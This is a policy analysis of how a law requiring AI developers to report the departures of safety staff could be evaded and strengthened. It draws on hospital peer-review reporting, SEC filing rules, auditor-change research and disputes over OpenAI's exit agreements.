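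If a doctor agrees not to use his privileges while the hospital investigates, NPDB's *Q&A* on such agreements also treats this as a resignation that the hospital must report. NPDB's *Q&A* on lapsed privileges applies the same rule to an appointment that expires during an investigation. NPDB (2024) gives the example of a surgeon who resigned after her hospital offered to let her return with restrictions. She argued that the offer had ended the investigation, but the hospital had never formally closed the investigation, so her resignation was reportable.

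The 2018 update added a section on how to count the 30 days. For example, a hospital that requires another doctor to attend a surgeon's next ten operations, without setting an end date, must report the restriction if it lasts more than 30 days, even if everyone expected it to end sooner. This follows the principle that the hospital's label for a restriction doesn't matter.

A court has also rejected the argument that a doctor's intentions matter. In *Breda v. United States of America* (2023), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a doctor at a veterans' hospital had resigned six days before his dismissal would have taken effect and had asked the hospital to backdate the resignation by almost two months. He argued that he hadn't meant to give up his privileges. The judge held that only the resignation and the open investigation counted. If intentions mattered, officials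 would have to weigh conflicting testimony about what each side had intended. The judge also pointed out that without the rule on resignations, any doctor who expected a penalty could avoid a report by leaving first.

*Breda* reached court because the hospital filed a report and the doctor objected. When a bargain works, neither side has a reason to sue, so court cases are weak evidence of how often hospitals and doctors still make such bargains.

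Under the broader definition, a hospital and a doctor can also agree on a resignation before any inquiry begins. Becker's Hospital Review relays a report that hospitals warn doctors to resign before an investigation starts. Under the guidebook, a hospital that reports a resignation should have evidence that an investigation was under way, such as committee minutes or a notice to the doctor. If a department head informally suggests that a surgeon look for another job, there may be no such evidence. Separately from evasion, critics say the broad definition discourages peer review.

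### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI obtained departing employees' silence by threatening to take away their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work. Until May 2024, it asked them to promise never to criticise the company. They couldn't even mention that the agreement existed, according to a report by Kelsey Piper in Vox, which Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. A separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, according to a second Vox report quoted by mhlakhani (2024). A California employment lawyer called such threats "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

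Normally a company must offer something new in return for silence. In the example above, it would have to pay the head of testing at least $300,000. But if it can credibly threaten to take $2 million of her own equity, it may not have to pay her anything. The cost of evading, E, is then close to zero, even though she has a great deal at stake.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* says this put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk, an amount that news reports estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. AIWI also cites an estimate that over 500 people may have signed. It dates the threat to equity to 2017, but this is probably too early. In *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a former employee who worked at OpenAI that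 year says that staff had no equity to lose at the time and that the threat applied only to employees after 2019.

It's unclear how much criticism the agreements prevented. In the same discussion, another former employee says fear of losing money never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, as did informal pressures such as the risk that others would be less willing to collaborate or that colleagues still at a lab would face trouble. This person had signed the agreement and spoke after OpenAI offered to release them, so their account can't represent people who stayed silent.

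OpenAI changed course within a week of Vox's first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision (statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). However, Vox published company documents with his signature, and Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about the provision (Fortune, 2025).

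The company also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Piper wrote on LessWrong that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and they are often the people a regulator would most want to hear from.

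Even people whom OpenAI released from its ban on criticism weren't always sure they could say they had been released. One wrote that the company's email lifted that ban but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked the personnel department for permission before speaking about it.

Anthropic also stopped using such terms in its standard severance agreements in mid-2024. These changes were voluntary, and LawAI points out that the law still generally lets developers ask for broad promises of silence. Google DeepMind was using such a promise in Britain as recently as 2026. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes employment contracts that banned staff from criticising Google for life. In the autumn a Google executive said the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google removed the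 lifetime restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

None of these agreements concerned an official report, because no law required one, but they show that a developer could use an exit agreement to discourage a departing employee from contradicting its report. The sums at stake have probably grown. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

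### Reporting every departure

Under a cause-neutral trigger, a developer would have to report everyone who leaves a covered role, whatever the reason. It could not avoid a report by paying someone to call their departure mutual, or by getting them out before an investigation opens.

If the duty to report depended on why someone left, developers would have the same loophole that hospitals have. Suppose a report is due only if the person made a written safety objection in the past year. A manager who expects a disagreement could suggest talking it over, then offer the researcher a generous severance package before they write anything down. The rule could also cover spoken objections, but it would then depend on people's memories of a conversation.

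If every safety researcher's departure produces the same report, the report doesn't reflect badly on any of them, so they have less reason to want a deal that describes a contested departure as mutual. US rules on reporting brokers' departures and UK rules on references in finance also limit what firms and departing staff can settle privately.

The company and the departing employee can still agree on what the report says. At the invented developer, 30 safety staff leave in a year, six of them over a safety objection. Suppose four of the six accept a deal. Under a cause-based trigger, the regulator receives two reports and cannot tell that four are missing. Under a cause-neutral trigger, it receives 30 reports, of which two mention an objection and 28 don't. Four of those 28 are misleading, and the regulator could not identify them from the reports alone.

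The regulator could ask the people who left whether their departure was mutual. If each report included the leaver's name and contact details, in confidence, an official spending an hour on each call could reach all 28 people in under a week. Someone who has agreed not to volunteer a complaint may still be unwilling to lie when an official asks a direct question. If the duty covered the whole company, with 430 departures a year, the regulator would probably have to call a sample.

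A regulator's call to a former employee is useful only if that person feels free to answer. A duty to report safety staff departures, whatever the reason for them, therefore works much better alongside a ban on agreements that restrict what leavers can tell the regulator.

### Banning agreements to stay silent

The law could bar developers and departing employees from contracting out of the duty. The ban would have to protect the company's report, the employee's statement and any answers to the regulator's questions. It should also cover clauses that keep the agreement itself secret, or employees could again need permission to mention it, as the OpenAI employee did. And it should bar the company from promising particular wording in its report, so that a developer couldn't say it was contractually bound to write "mutual".

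In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any contract term to the extent that it stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make restrictive nondisclosure agreements unenforceable, according to AIWI. But both protect only disclosures that meet legal criteria, and someone who left because the company kept cutting the time for safety tests may not know whether reporting this would qualify. A ban on restrictive contract terms written for an exit-disclosure duty could protect anything the person tells the regulator about why they left.

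A void clause can still keep people quiet if the company is allowed to leave it in the contract. Section 43J already applied to the Google DeepMind staff who protested, yet one of them worried that the ban on criticism would silence colleagues anyway. The employee told The Washington Post that if a court wouldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". LawAI also says that an agreement can deter someone from speaking even when a court might refuse to enforce it. The law should therefore fine developers for including such a term. Exit papers should also state, near the signature, that the person can tell the regulator anything about their departure and that doing so can't cost them money or equity.

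Such a rule would be fairly easy to check. Developers reuse standard exit agreements, so a regulator who read one set would often know what most departing employees had signed. Individually negotiated terms are harder to find, but the company could file a copy of each agreement with its report.

A ban can't stop an unspoken understanding. The head of testing might stay silent without being asked, because she knows that the company decides who can take part in its next share sale, or that her former boss will be giving her references for years. A drafter could forbid the company from excluding people from share sales because of what they told the regulator, and let them complain if it does. That would still leave references, invitations to collaborate and the other informal pressures the former OpenAI employee described.

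### Disclosing payments for silence

The duty could also require developers to list in each report any money, equity or other benefit that depends on the departing employee's silence or on an agreed description of the departure. If OpenAI had been under such a duty, its first filings would have revealed the threat to vested equity, because employees had to sign to keep it. Outsiders learned of the threat only after Kokotajlo refused to sign and said so.

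Disclosing exit terms would work best against unusual payments. If most leavers receive three months' salary and the head of testing receives $1.15 million, an official has a good reason to call her first. If everyone receives the same package and signs the same promise, disclosure reveals the policy but not which of the 30 leavers had objections. A developer could make its standard package generous for that reason, but paying all 30 leavers $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year to silence at most six people.

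Developers could disguise payments too. They might hire the leaver as a consultant for a year, vest some of her shares early, or invest in her new company. A rule that covers only "payments for silence" would miss these if the developer recorded another reason for them. Hospitals' use of leaves of absence suggests this risk is real. The NPDB's response to relabelling would work here as well. The company would have to report everything of value it gave the leaver beyond ordinary pay in, say, the year around her departure, whatever it called the benefit. The regulator could keep the amounts confidential to protect the financial privacy of leavers, most of whom would have nothing else to hide.

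Disclosure is weaker than a ban because it allows the bargain to go ahead, but it can point officials to an understanding that isn't in any contract. For example, an official who sees that a researcher left two weeks before a release and then received a $400,000 consulting contract can ask what work she is doing for the money.

### What leavers might lose

One objection to the ban is that it would hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In the example, the head of testing would have received $1.15 million for keeping quiet. She valued having her objection on file at $300,000, so the ban would leave her $850,000 worse off. A developer that can't buy silence might also offer less severance to everyone. Some people may rely on that money, especially if they have lost their job and can't afford a lawsuit.

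However, the $850,000 comes from hiding information that the law is meant to obtain, so it is a weak reason to allow the deal. Under a ban, leavers would keep most of their other bargaining power, because they could still accept money for dropping a claim of unfair dismissal, helping with a handover or agreeing not to recruit former colleagues. A ban would also help people in the position of OpenAI's former employees, who stood to keep only what they had already earned. Such people would lose no payment and would no longer have to choose between keeping their equity and telling the regulator why they left.

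A drafter could reduce the cost to leavers by banning only agreements that limit what they tell the regulator. The head of testing could then file her statement confidentially and still accept money for not criticising the company in public. If three-quarters of the $2 million cost came from publicity, her public silence would be worth up to $1.5 million to the company. The public and other AI developers wouldn't see her account.

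A broader ban on silencing agreements would let a departing employee speak to everyone, but would also stop her from agreeing to mutual silence. Some leavers want mutual silence because it prevents a former employer from attacking them while they look for work or raise money for a new company. If exit reports go to a regulator, the narrower ban, which protects only what leavers tell the regulator, seems the better choice. If the reports are public, the ban would have to be broader so that leavers can publicly correct the company's account.

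## Choosing when a departure happens and when it is reported

A developer that can't buy a departing employee's silence may still be able to influence when she leaves and when the regulator hears about it. A delay matters most if it lasts until after a disputed release, because an official then can't ask for her test results before the model comes out.

A company can change when a safety employee leaves, for example by giving her other work first, putting her on long paid leave, or making her departure part of a reorganisation or layoff. It can also keep the departure date and change when it reports the departure, by arguing that she gave notice later than she says or by filing when few people are paying attention. The company can change the timing of the report without her cooperation, which it often needs to change the departure itself.

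Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* relays a report that Google DeepMind keeps some of its UK staff on the payroll after they quit, paying them to do nothing for six months, or in fewer cases up to a year, so that they can't join a competitor straight away. Google says that such terms are standard in the market and that it uses them selectively, according to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025). If an exit-disclosure duty counted from the last day of employment, this leave would delay the report by six to twelve months, even if nobody intended it to.

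### Starting the deadline at notice

US securities rules start the reporting period much earlier. When a director of a listed company resigns, the company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of the director's notice of a decision to resign. The notice can be spoken, and it counts even if the resignation is conditional or needs the board's acceptance, according to SEC staff guidance that the accounting firm PwC reproduces. The filing must also give the date the resignation takes effect. Discussing or considering resignation doesn't count as notice, and the staff decide case by case whether a conversation went further than that.

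Companies argue about that line because a late filing bars them for at least a year from using Form S-3, a short form for registering new securities. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains this bar in its account of a dispute between SEC staff and Klotho Neurosciences.

Edward Cong Wang, a Klotho director, resigned by email on Sunday 25 August 2024. The company reported that date in the Form 8-K it filed on Friday 30 August. According to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a filing about a Sunday event is due on Thursday, so Klotho was a day late. The filing would have been on time if Wang had resigned on Monday. SEC staff objected when Klotho later tried to use Form S-3.

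Klotho replied that the resignation became final only on the Monday, when the company contacted Wang to confirm that he was leaving and he declined to use his contractual right to name a successor. Klotho had given this explanation in an amended filing in July 2025, nearly eleven months after the email.

The argument looks weak, since Wang had put his decision in writing on the Sunday and acceptance is irrelevant under the guidance. But the staff let the registration take effect a few days later, and *Director Resignations* (2025) notes that they made no further comment on the point. Without their reasons, other companies can't safely assume that a confirming phone call restarts the reporting period. Still, Klotho kept its access to Form S-3 by redefining when a written resignation became a decision.

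A spoken resignation is much more open to dispute than a written one. If a researcher tells her manager "I don't see how I can stay if we release this", she may have decided to leave or may only be considering it. Barnes & Thornburg recommend a memo that teaches directors and senior leaders the difference, so that they don't trigger the reporting deadline by accident. This is ordinary compliance advice, but readers can also use it to discuss a resignation for weeks without giving notice.

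A drafter could deal with Klotho's argument by stating that a later confirmation never restarts the deadline. If notice is spoken, the departing employee could enter her own date on the company's report, and the regulator could ask about any gap between her date and the company's. SEC staff suggest that companies require directors to send their notice to one official, the corporate secretary. An AI developer could do the same, but the law should count notice to a manager too. Otherwise the company could encourage unhappy staff to talk to their managers first and treat those talks as discussion rather than notice.

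A notice rule is less effective when the company ends the relationship, because the company picks the date. Under SEC guidance, for example, a company doesn't have to file anything when it decides not to renominate a director at the next annual meeting, unless the director responds by resigning or refusing to stand. A developer could similarly let a critic's fixed-term contract run out. To cover this, the reporting deadline could start when the company tells her that it won't renew.

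### Filing when few people are watching

Companies seem to release bad news at quiet times. Segal and Segal (2016), in *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, collected Form 8-K filings from 2005 to 2013 and excluded those that contained earnings. They also excluded companies that always filed at the same time, since those companies weren't timing their filings to hide bad news. This left 167,470 filings by 5,685 listed companies.

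Companies made 51% of these filings after trading hours, and 62% of those with plainly bad news, such as a delisting notice or a warning that past accounts were unreliable. They made 10% of all the filings, and 16% of the plainly bad ones, after hours on the last trading day of the week. The odds of an after-hours filing were about 50% higher for plainly bad news, after controlling for company size, share volatility and other differences.

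Segal and Segal's study is decent evidence that managers time bad news, but not that they time departures in particular. Filings on directors and officers who left or joined made up about a quarter of the sample, and Segal and Segal didn't classify these as clearly bad news. They also found that companies without traded shares were no more likely to file bad news after hours than other news. An AI developer with no share price to protect may therefore care less about what time of day it reports a departure, though it might still avoid the week of a funding round.

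The managers gained little from the timing, because share prices reacted to bad news just as strongly whenever it came out. Releasing unrelated good news on the same day seems to work better. *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), by Rawson, Twedt and Watkins, summarises their study of 49,652 filings that companies had accompanied with a press release on the same day. In a third of cases, the press release was about something else. Companies with bad news to file were 7% more likely than others to put out unrelated good news alongside it. When they did, fewer people downloaded the filing and the share price took longer to adjust.

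A Friday evening report about a safety researcher might well get less attention than these share prices suggest, because journalists and the public, unlike professional investors, don't have money at stake or software that reads filings at any hour. The timing matters only if the reports are public, since an official who reads 30 confidential reports a year will read the one from Friday evening on Monday. If the reports are public, the regulator could publish each one itself at a fixed time, such as the Tuesday morning after it arrives. The company could still announce a new product that Tuesday, but it couldn't choose the hour at which the report is published.

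### What a date can reveal

The timing of a departure can be more informative than the reason a company gives for it. The best evidence for this comes from companies that fire their auditors, the outside accountants who check their books. The company must report the firing on Form 8-K and disclose any disagreements with the auditor. It should also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the filing, as Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* advises.

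Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied about 1,400 auditor firings and found that disclosed disagreements and other concerns did not predict whether the company would later have to correct its accounts, according to Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*. A later correction was roughly 40% more likely if the company fired the auditor after the second quarter of its financial year, yet companies were no more likely to disclose a dispute when the firing was late.

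Companies usually hire their auditor for the year early on. One that fires the auditor in the autumn has changed its mind within months, and a dispute over the accounts is an obvious possible cause. A late change could also cause errors by leaving the new auditor too little time to learn the business. Burks and Stevens considered this but concluded that undisclosed conflict explained the pattern better, according to their abstract in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*. The pattern also held after they controlled for what the company had disclosed.

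An earlier draft of the study, based on 3,976 dismissals, reported a larger effect than 40%. It found that a late firing roughly doubled the odds of a correction within two years and more than quadrupled the odds of a serious weakness in the company's financial controls, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Other research agrees on the main point. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* (2023) found that companies that changed auditor in the last phase of an audit were riskier than those that switched at other times, but they didn't disclose more problems.

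The fact that a company has changed auditor is informative even without a reason. *Changing Auditors?* (2025) reports figures from the US audit regulator for 2005 to 2024. Around 3% of companies a year had to make a serious correction to their accounts, and just under 30% of those corrections followed a change of auditor in the previous year. In a typical year, only 11% of companies changed auditor. These figures imply that roughly 8% of companies that change auditor go on to make a serious correction, compared with about 2.4% of the rest. A regulator could learn this much from a cause-neutral report that gave only a name and a date.

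A company can easily give a false reason for a departure, but a false date is easier to catch, and the actual date can be hard to change. To fire its auditor in March instead of October, a company must know in March that a dispute is coming. An AI developer can describe a resignation as personal, but it may not be able to stop the researcher from resigning the day after a release decision. Dates can also show how much money an employee gave up by leaving. Jacob Coxon's unvested equity would have suggested a strong motive even if he had never explained himself.

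Once people know that a date attracts suspicion, companies have a reason to avoid it. Burks told CFO that finance chiefs with legitimate reasons for a change should make it before the second quarter ends, to avoid getting "lumped in with the bad apples". The law firm Fredrikson repeated the advice in *Planning to Change Auditors?*. It is not known how many companies followed it, but hospitals that kept penalties under the 30-day threshold were responding to a similar incentive.

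If only companies with nothing to hide move their departure dates, the remaining late firings are more likely to involve a dispute. But if companies with disputes can move theirs too, the date no longer helps identify disputes. Whether an AI developer can move a date depends largely on how early it sees a resignation coming. A sudden resignation over a release decision is hard to reschedule, but a manager who has known for months that a researcher is unhappy has time to move her to another team.

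### Reassigned in January, gone in August

Suppose a researcher who tests models for biological risks objects to the release of a model. On 11 January 2027 the developer moves her to a product team, where she has no safety duties. It releases the model on 5 April. On 2 August she gives notice, and the developer puts her on six months' paid leave, so her employment ends on 2 February 2028.

Whether the developer must report her departure depends on the length of the look-back period and on the date from which the company counts back:

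| Counting back from | Six-month look-back | Twelve-month look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, 2 August 2027 | Reaches 2 February 2027: no report | Reaches 2 August 2026: report due |
| End of employment, 2 February 2028 | Reaches 2 August 2027: no report | Reaches 2 February 2027: no report |

With a six-month look-back, the January move is early enough that the company would not have to report her departure. A twelve-month look-back would cover her, but only if the company counts back from the date of her notice. If it counts back from the end of her employment, six months of paid leave is enough to put the move outside the twelve months too.

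To get past a twelve-month period that runs back from notice, the company would have to persuade her to wait until after 11 January 2028 to resign. A retention bonus might persuade her. But by then the model would have been out for nine months and a report would probably do less damage, so the company would have less reason to pay the bonus.

A longer look-back period would add few reports. If 15 of the invented developer's 150 safety staff move to other work each year and then leave at the same rate as the rest of the company, about 14% a year, a twelve-month period would add about two reports a year to the usual 30, and a 24-month period about four. The main argument against 24 months is that someone who left safety work two years ago may know little about current models. Twelve months, counted back from notice, seems a sensible minimum, and a drafter who worries that companies would wait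 out that period could extend it with few extra reports.

SEC staff guidance ties coverage to a document instead of a number of months. The rule on executives covers certain officers because of how much they earn, but an officer named in the company's latest filing on executive pay stays covered even if the company has since cut their pay. An exit-disclosure duty could likewise apply to everyone on the last register of covered staff. By itself, that would keep someone covered only until the next quarterly register, so the researcher would drop off at the end of March, more than four months before she resigned.

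No look-back can make up for the delay in reporting. Even under the best rule in the table, with 15 days to file, the regulator would hear about the researcher on 17 August, more than four months after the release. Requiring the developer to report the reassignment itself would solve this. SEC staff already take a similar approach to a listed company's chief operating officer. If the company gives the officer's duties to other people, it must report a termination, even if the officer stays and keeps the title. Under the same approach, the developer would have to report the researcher's move by 26 January, ten weeks before the release.

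At the invented developer, reporting internal moves would add 15 reports a year to the 30 on departures. Most would be about people who simply wanted a change, and the company would give the same reason for the rest. But an official would have time to call the researcher while her test results still mattered. The researcher might find it easier to talk about a move than a resignation, or she might find it harder because she would still work at the company.

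### Safety staff within a layoff

A layoff can hide a contested departure without any false statement about dates. Suppose the invented developer cuts 300 of its 3,000 jobs, including those of three safety researchers who have objected to a release. If it can file a single report of "300 positions eliminated", nobody outside the company will know that the three researchers were among those laid off. A researcher who was about to resign might be glad to be included, because she would get severance pay.

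Under a rule that required separate reporting, the developer would file one report for each covered person, plus a count of covered staff and the total number laid off. These figures would reveal a large cut to safety work. If the developer chose people at random, about 15 of its 150 safety staff would lose their jobs, and the chance of losing 24 or more would be under 2%. Developers don't choose at random, and one that has dropped a product may have good reason to cut the team that tested it, but a cut of 24 would still justify asking the developer about it.

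The regulator couldn't detect the three objectors from the count alone. Adding them to the 15 would bring the total to 18, and a random layoff would reach that number about a quarter of the time. The regulator would need the individual reports, each of which should state whether the departing person had raised a safety objection or given notice before the company drew up its list. If the company left out an objection, it would be making a false statement about a named person whom the regulator can call.

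Reporting each departure separately would add almost no paperwork, since a company that lays people off already has a list of them. The requirement also needs to cover reorganisations, so that a developer that dissolves a safety team files a report for each member who leaves instead of taking another job in the company.

### Exits counted beside model releases

A regulator could also publish, perhaps every six months, the number of safety staff who left each developer in the weeks around each major release. These counts wouldn't identify anyone, and they could reveal a pattern that no single report shows.

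However, the number of departures is small. Suppose the invented developer releases four models a year and the regulator counts exits in the four weeks before each release. These 16 weeks make up 31% of the year, so if the 30 departures were spread evenly, about nine would fall within them. If all six objectors left during those weeks and the other 24 people left at random times, the count would rise to about 13. But chance alone would produce 13 or more about one year in ten, so even this extreme case would be weak evidence. Several years of data or comparisons between developers would help, though few developers have large safety teams.

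Departures aren't spread evenly over time. People tend to wait for a bonus, a vesting date or a chance to sell shares before leaving, so a model release shortly after one of these dates would seem to drive people away even if they had already planned to go. Auditor firings follow a regular calendar, so a late one stands out. For safety staff, the regulator would have to work out a calendar for each developer from its reported vesting and share-sale dates.

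A developer might respond by persuading unhappy staff to stay until after a release, which would lower the count of departures before it and raise the count afterwards. Counting departures in the four weeks before and the four weeks after the release would catch some of these delays. The developer could also postpone the release, but that might do some good if it did so because its own safety staff objected.

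## The company's account of why someone left

Even if a company can't change the date of a departure, it can choose how to describe it. It usually gives its account first, because it knows about a resignation or dismissal before outsiders do and has lawyers and a press office to help. The person who left may have no job, no access to her old email and a lawyer who tells her to say nothing.

Suppose the head of biological-risk testing has objected to a release. The company could write that she left "to pursue other opportunities", which is hard to disprove because most people who leave a job do something else next. It could investigate whether she mishandled confidential documents, or add critical notes to her performance file, then cite the findings or the notes when she leaves. It could brief a journalist before she speaks publicly, so that her account first appears as a reply to an accusation.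 If she has said she can't stay unless someone repeats the tests, the company could treat that as a resignation and announce that it has accepted it.

Any of these accounts might be true. People who object to releases also leave for more money, break confidentiality rules and do bad work. If an employee complains of harassment, the company has to look into it even when the accused has recently criticised a release. Companies sometimes need to correct the press, as Anthropic may have been doing when it said Mrinank Sharma wasn't its head of safety. A company may also use a bland phrase to be kind to someone who was failing at the job. A company-response rule therefore has to make false accounts riskier while leaving companies free to give true but unflattering ones.

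### Four disagreements in 3,825 filings

Large companies almost never state officially that someone left over a disagreement. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov examined 54,404 Form 8-K filings from 2016 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Of these, 3,825 concerned the resignation of a director or senior executive, and companies disclosed a disagreement in four of them, or about 0.1%.

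Those four cases involved 12 directors. Six left the energy company Williams together in 2016, after they failed to remove its chief executive. Four left Bio-Rad Laboratories in 2017 over executive personnel and governance. Dominique Mielle left the California utility PG&E in 2020, partly over its decision to keep a consulting firm. Steven Shulman left Walgreens Boots Alliance in 2022 after the board declined to class him as independent.

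The 3,825 filings cover both directors and executives, whom the law treats differently. Under the SEC's *Form 8-K*, a company must describe the disagreement if a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a dispute over its "operations, policies or practices" that an executive officer knows about. When a chief executive or finance chief leaves, the company has to report only the fact and the date. Companies could therefore have left a disagreement out of many of these filings and still complied fully. But even if only a quarter of the filings concerned directors, the share of those that reported a disagreement would still be only about 0.4%.

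Studies of other companies found more disagreements. Keren Bar-Hava and colleagues studied independent directors who resigned between 2004 and 2012, and Eckstein and Granov report that about 1.6% of those resignations came with a disclosed disagreement. An earlier study by Marshall found 278 departures over disagreements from 1994 to 2006. Eckstein and Granov put that at around 5% of resignations, but they divided 13 years of disagreements by six years of resignations. Using yearly averages, the figure is closer to 2.3%. Their own sample includes only companies that were in the index when they collected the data, so it leaves out many that had collapsed or shrunk since 2016, where directors may have had more to protest about.

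A low count of reported disagreements doesn't prove that companies hide them, because directors also retire, reach term limits and take other jobs. Eckstein and Granov reply that board seats are well paid and prestigious, so few people would give one up without a quarrel. That reasoning seems weak, because a director can tire of a board without quarrelling with it. Eckstein and Granov also found that 293 of the 500 companies used three or more phrases for departures, such as "resign", "retire", "leave" and "not stand for re-election", which they interpret as a way of softening bad news. But retiring is different from declining to stand again, so some of the varied wording may just be accurate.

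Their better evidence comes from two cases in which the press later reported a dispute. In 2022 Meta announced that Peter Thiel, an early investor, would not stand for re-election to its board. Reporters later wrote that he had told Mark Zuckerberg and the board that the company was neglecting its social media business for the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. Eckstein and Granov also cite reports that he was leaving to support political candidates. Both accounts could be true. Meta had to disclose a disagreement only if it believed the disagreement had at least partly caused his departure, and its executives could honestly have believed that he was leaving because of politics.

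Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018, about a month after he started. Tesla reported no disagreement. CNBC later reported that he had left because Elon Musk and others weren't listening to his concerns about taking the company private. Eckstein and Granov treat Tesla's disclosure as improper, but Morton was an officer, so Tesla had to tell the SEC only that he had left and when. Morton also raised no concern about the company's leadership or financial reporting, even in his exit interview.

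Morton's silence points to a problem that rules on companies alone can't fix. Bar-Hava and colleagues found that departing directors often give benign reasons themselves. According to Eckstein and Granov, they have several motives: other boards avoid "troublemakers", the remaining directors may be friends, and a public row could lower the value of the shares they own. Two Delaware court decisions from 2013 also raised the possibility that a director who resigns in protest could be personally liable for abandoning the company. AI researchers don't have a director's legal duties to shareholders, but the other motives could apply to them just as strongly.

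### Gebru, Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

Three people who worked on AI ethics, safety or policy have publicly disputed their employer's account of why they left.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. A manager had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru responded with conditions and wrote that if Google didn't meet them, she would work out a leaving date after her holiday. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to an internal group. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet Google's standards for publication and that Gebru had chosen to resign. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

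Much of the correspondence soon became public, and the two sides agree on most of the events but disagree over whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed. A form that offered only those two options would have recorded Google's answer, "resigned". It would be more useful to ask who chose the last day. Google would find it harder to claim that Gebru chose the date than that she resigned, because she had proposed to discuss a date later and Google picked an immediate one.

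OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as The Information reported at the time. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies and had received a formal warning after sharing it with board members. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

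Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI denies that he shared a document, but they dispute whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal. Even if the document was confidential, OpenAI may have dismissed him for another reason. A company may tolerate a minor breach from people it likes and act on it when someone becomes a nuisance. To detect that, an official would need to know how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar documents, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the public could find out.

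The third case involves an allegation by a colleague. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who worked on product policy, after accusing her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Beiermeister said the allegation was false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

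Public evidence doesn't show who is right. If OpenAI used the allegation as a pretext, a rule that let it file the accusation unchallenged would add to the harm. If the colleague's complaint was genuine, a rule that stopped OpenAI from mentioning it would produce a misleading report, and might suggest to him that his complaint counted for less because the person he accused had opposed a product. A regulator could at least have asked both sides the same questions at the time and requested the documents. In all three disputes, outsiders had to rely on what each side chose to tell the press.

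### How auditors and directors can reply

US securities law already gives some departing people a right to reply. For example, a listed company must request a letter from a departing auditor. The company must report the departure within four business days and also file the letter, according to Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026). Perkins Coie explains that the company must give the auditor a copy of the report by the day it files the report, and then has ten business days to file the letter. An older version of the rule for small companies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 17 CFR 228.304*, also required the company to file the letter within two business days of receiving it, and allowed the auditor to send a short interim letter before a fuller one.

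The SEC gives a weaker right to directors who resign over a disagreement:

| Step | Former auditor | Director who leaves over a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Company files its account | Within four business days | Within four business days |
| Leaver receives a copy | By the day of filing | By the day of filing |
| Leaver's reply | Company must ask for a letter | Company must allow a letter |
| Company files the reply | Within ten business days of its own filing | Within two business days of receipt |
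| Leaver doesn't reply | Company should state this | Nothing further |

The company must also file anything the director has written to it about the circumstances of the resignation, so a director can put an objection on the public record by stating it in a resignation letter. Shulman did this at Walgreens, where he described his frustration with his time on the board. Bio-Rad, by contrast, mentioned disagreements over governance without giving details, and none of the four directors filed a reply.

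The director's right has a serious gap because it applies only to departures reported under the part of the form on disagreements and removals for cause. If the company decides that a resignation had nothing to do with a disagreement, it reports the departure under a different paragraph, which doesn't require it to show the director anything or invite a response. A director whose disagreement the company has denied is the most likely to want to reply, but may never receive the form.

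The auditor rule avoids this by covering every departure. It also requires more useful disclosures. A company must disclose any dispute over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it hadn't been settled to the auditor's satisfaction. This applies even if the dispute didn't cause the departure. Debevoise notes that a spoken complaint from the auditor is generally enough, but that early differences based on incomplete facts don't count if more information resolves them. The company must also report certain events from the past two financial years, such as a warning from the auditor that internal controls were too weak or that management's word was unreliable, even if nobody calls them disagreements.

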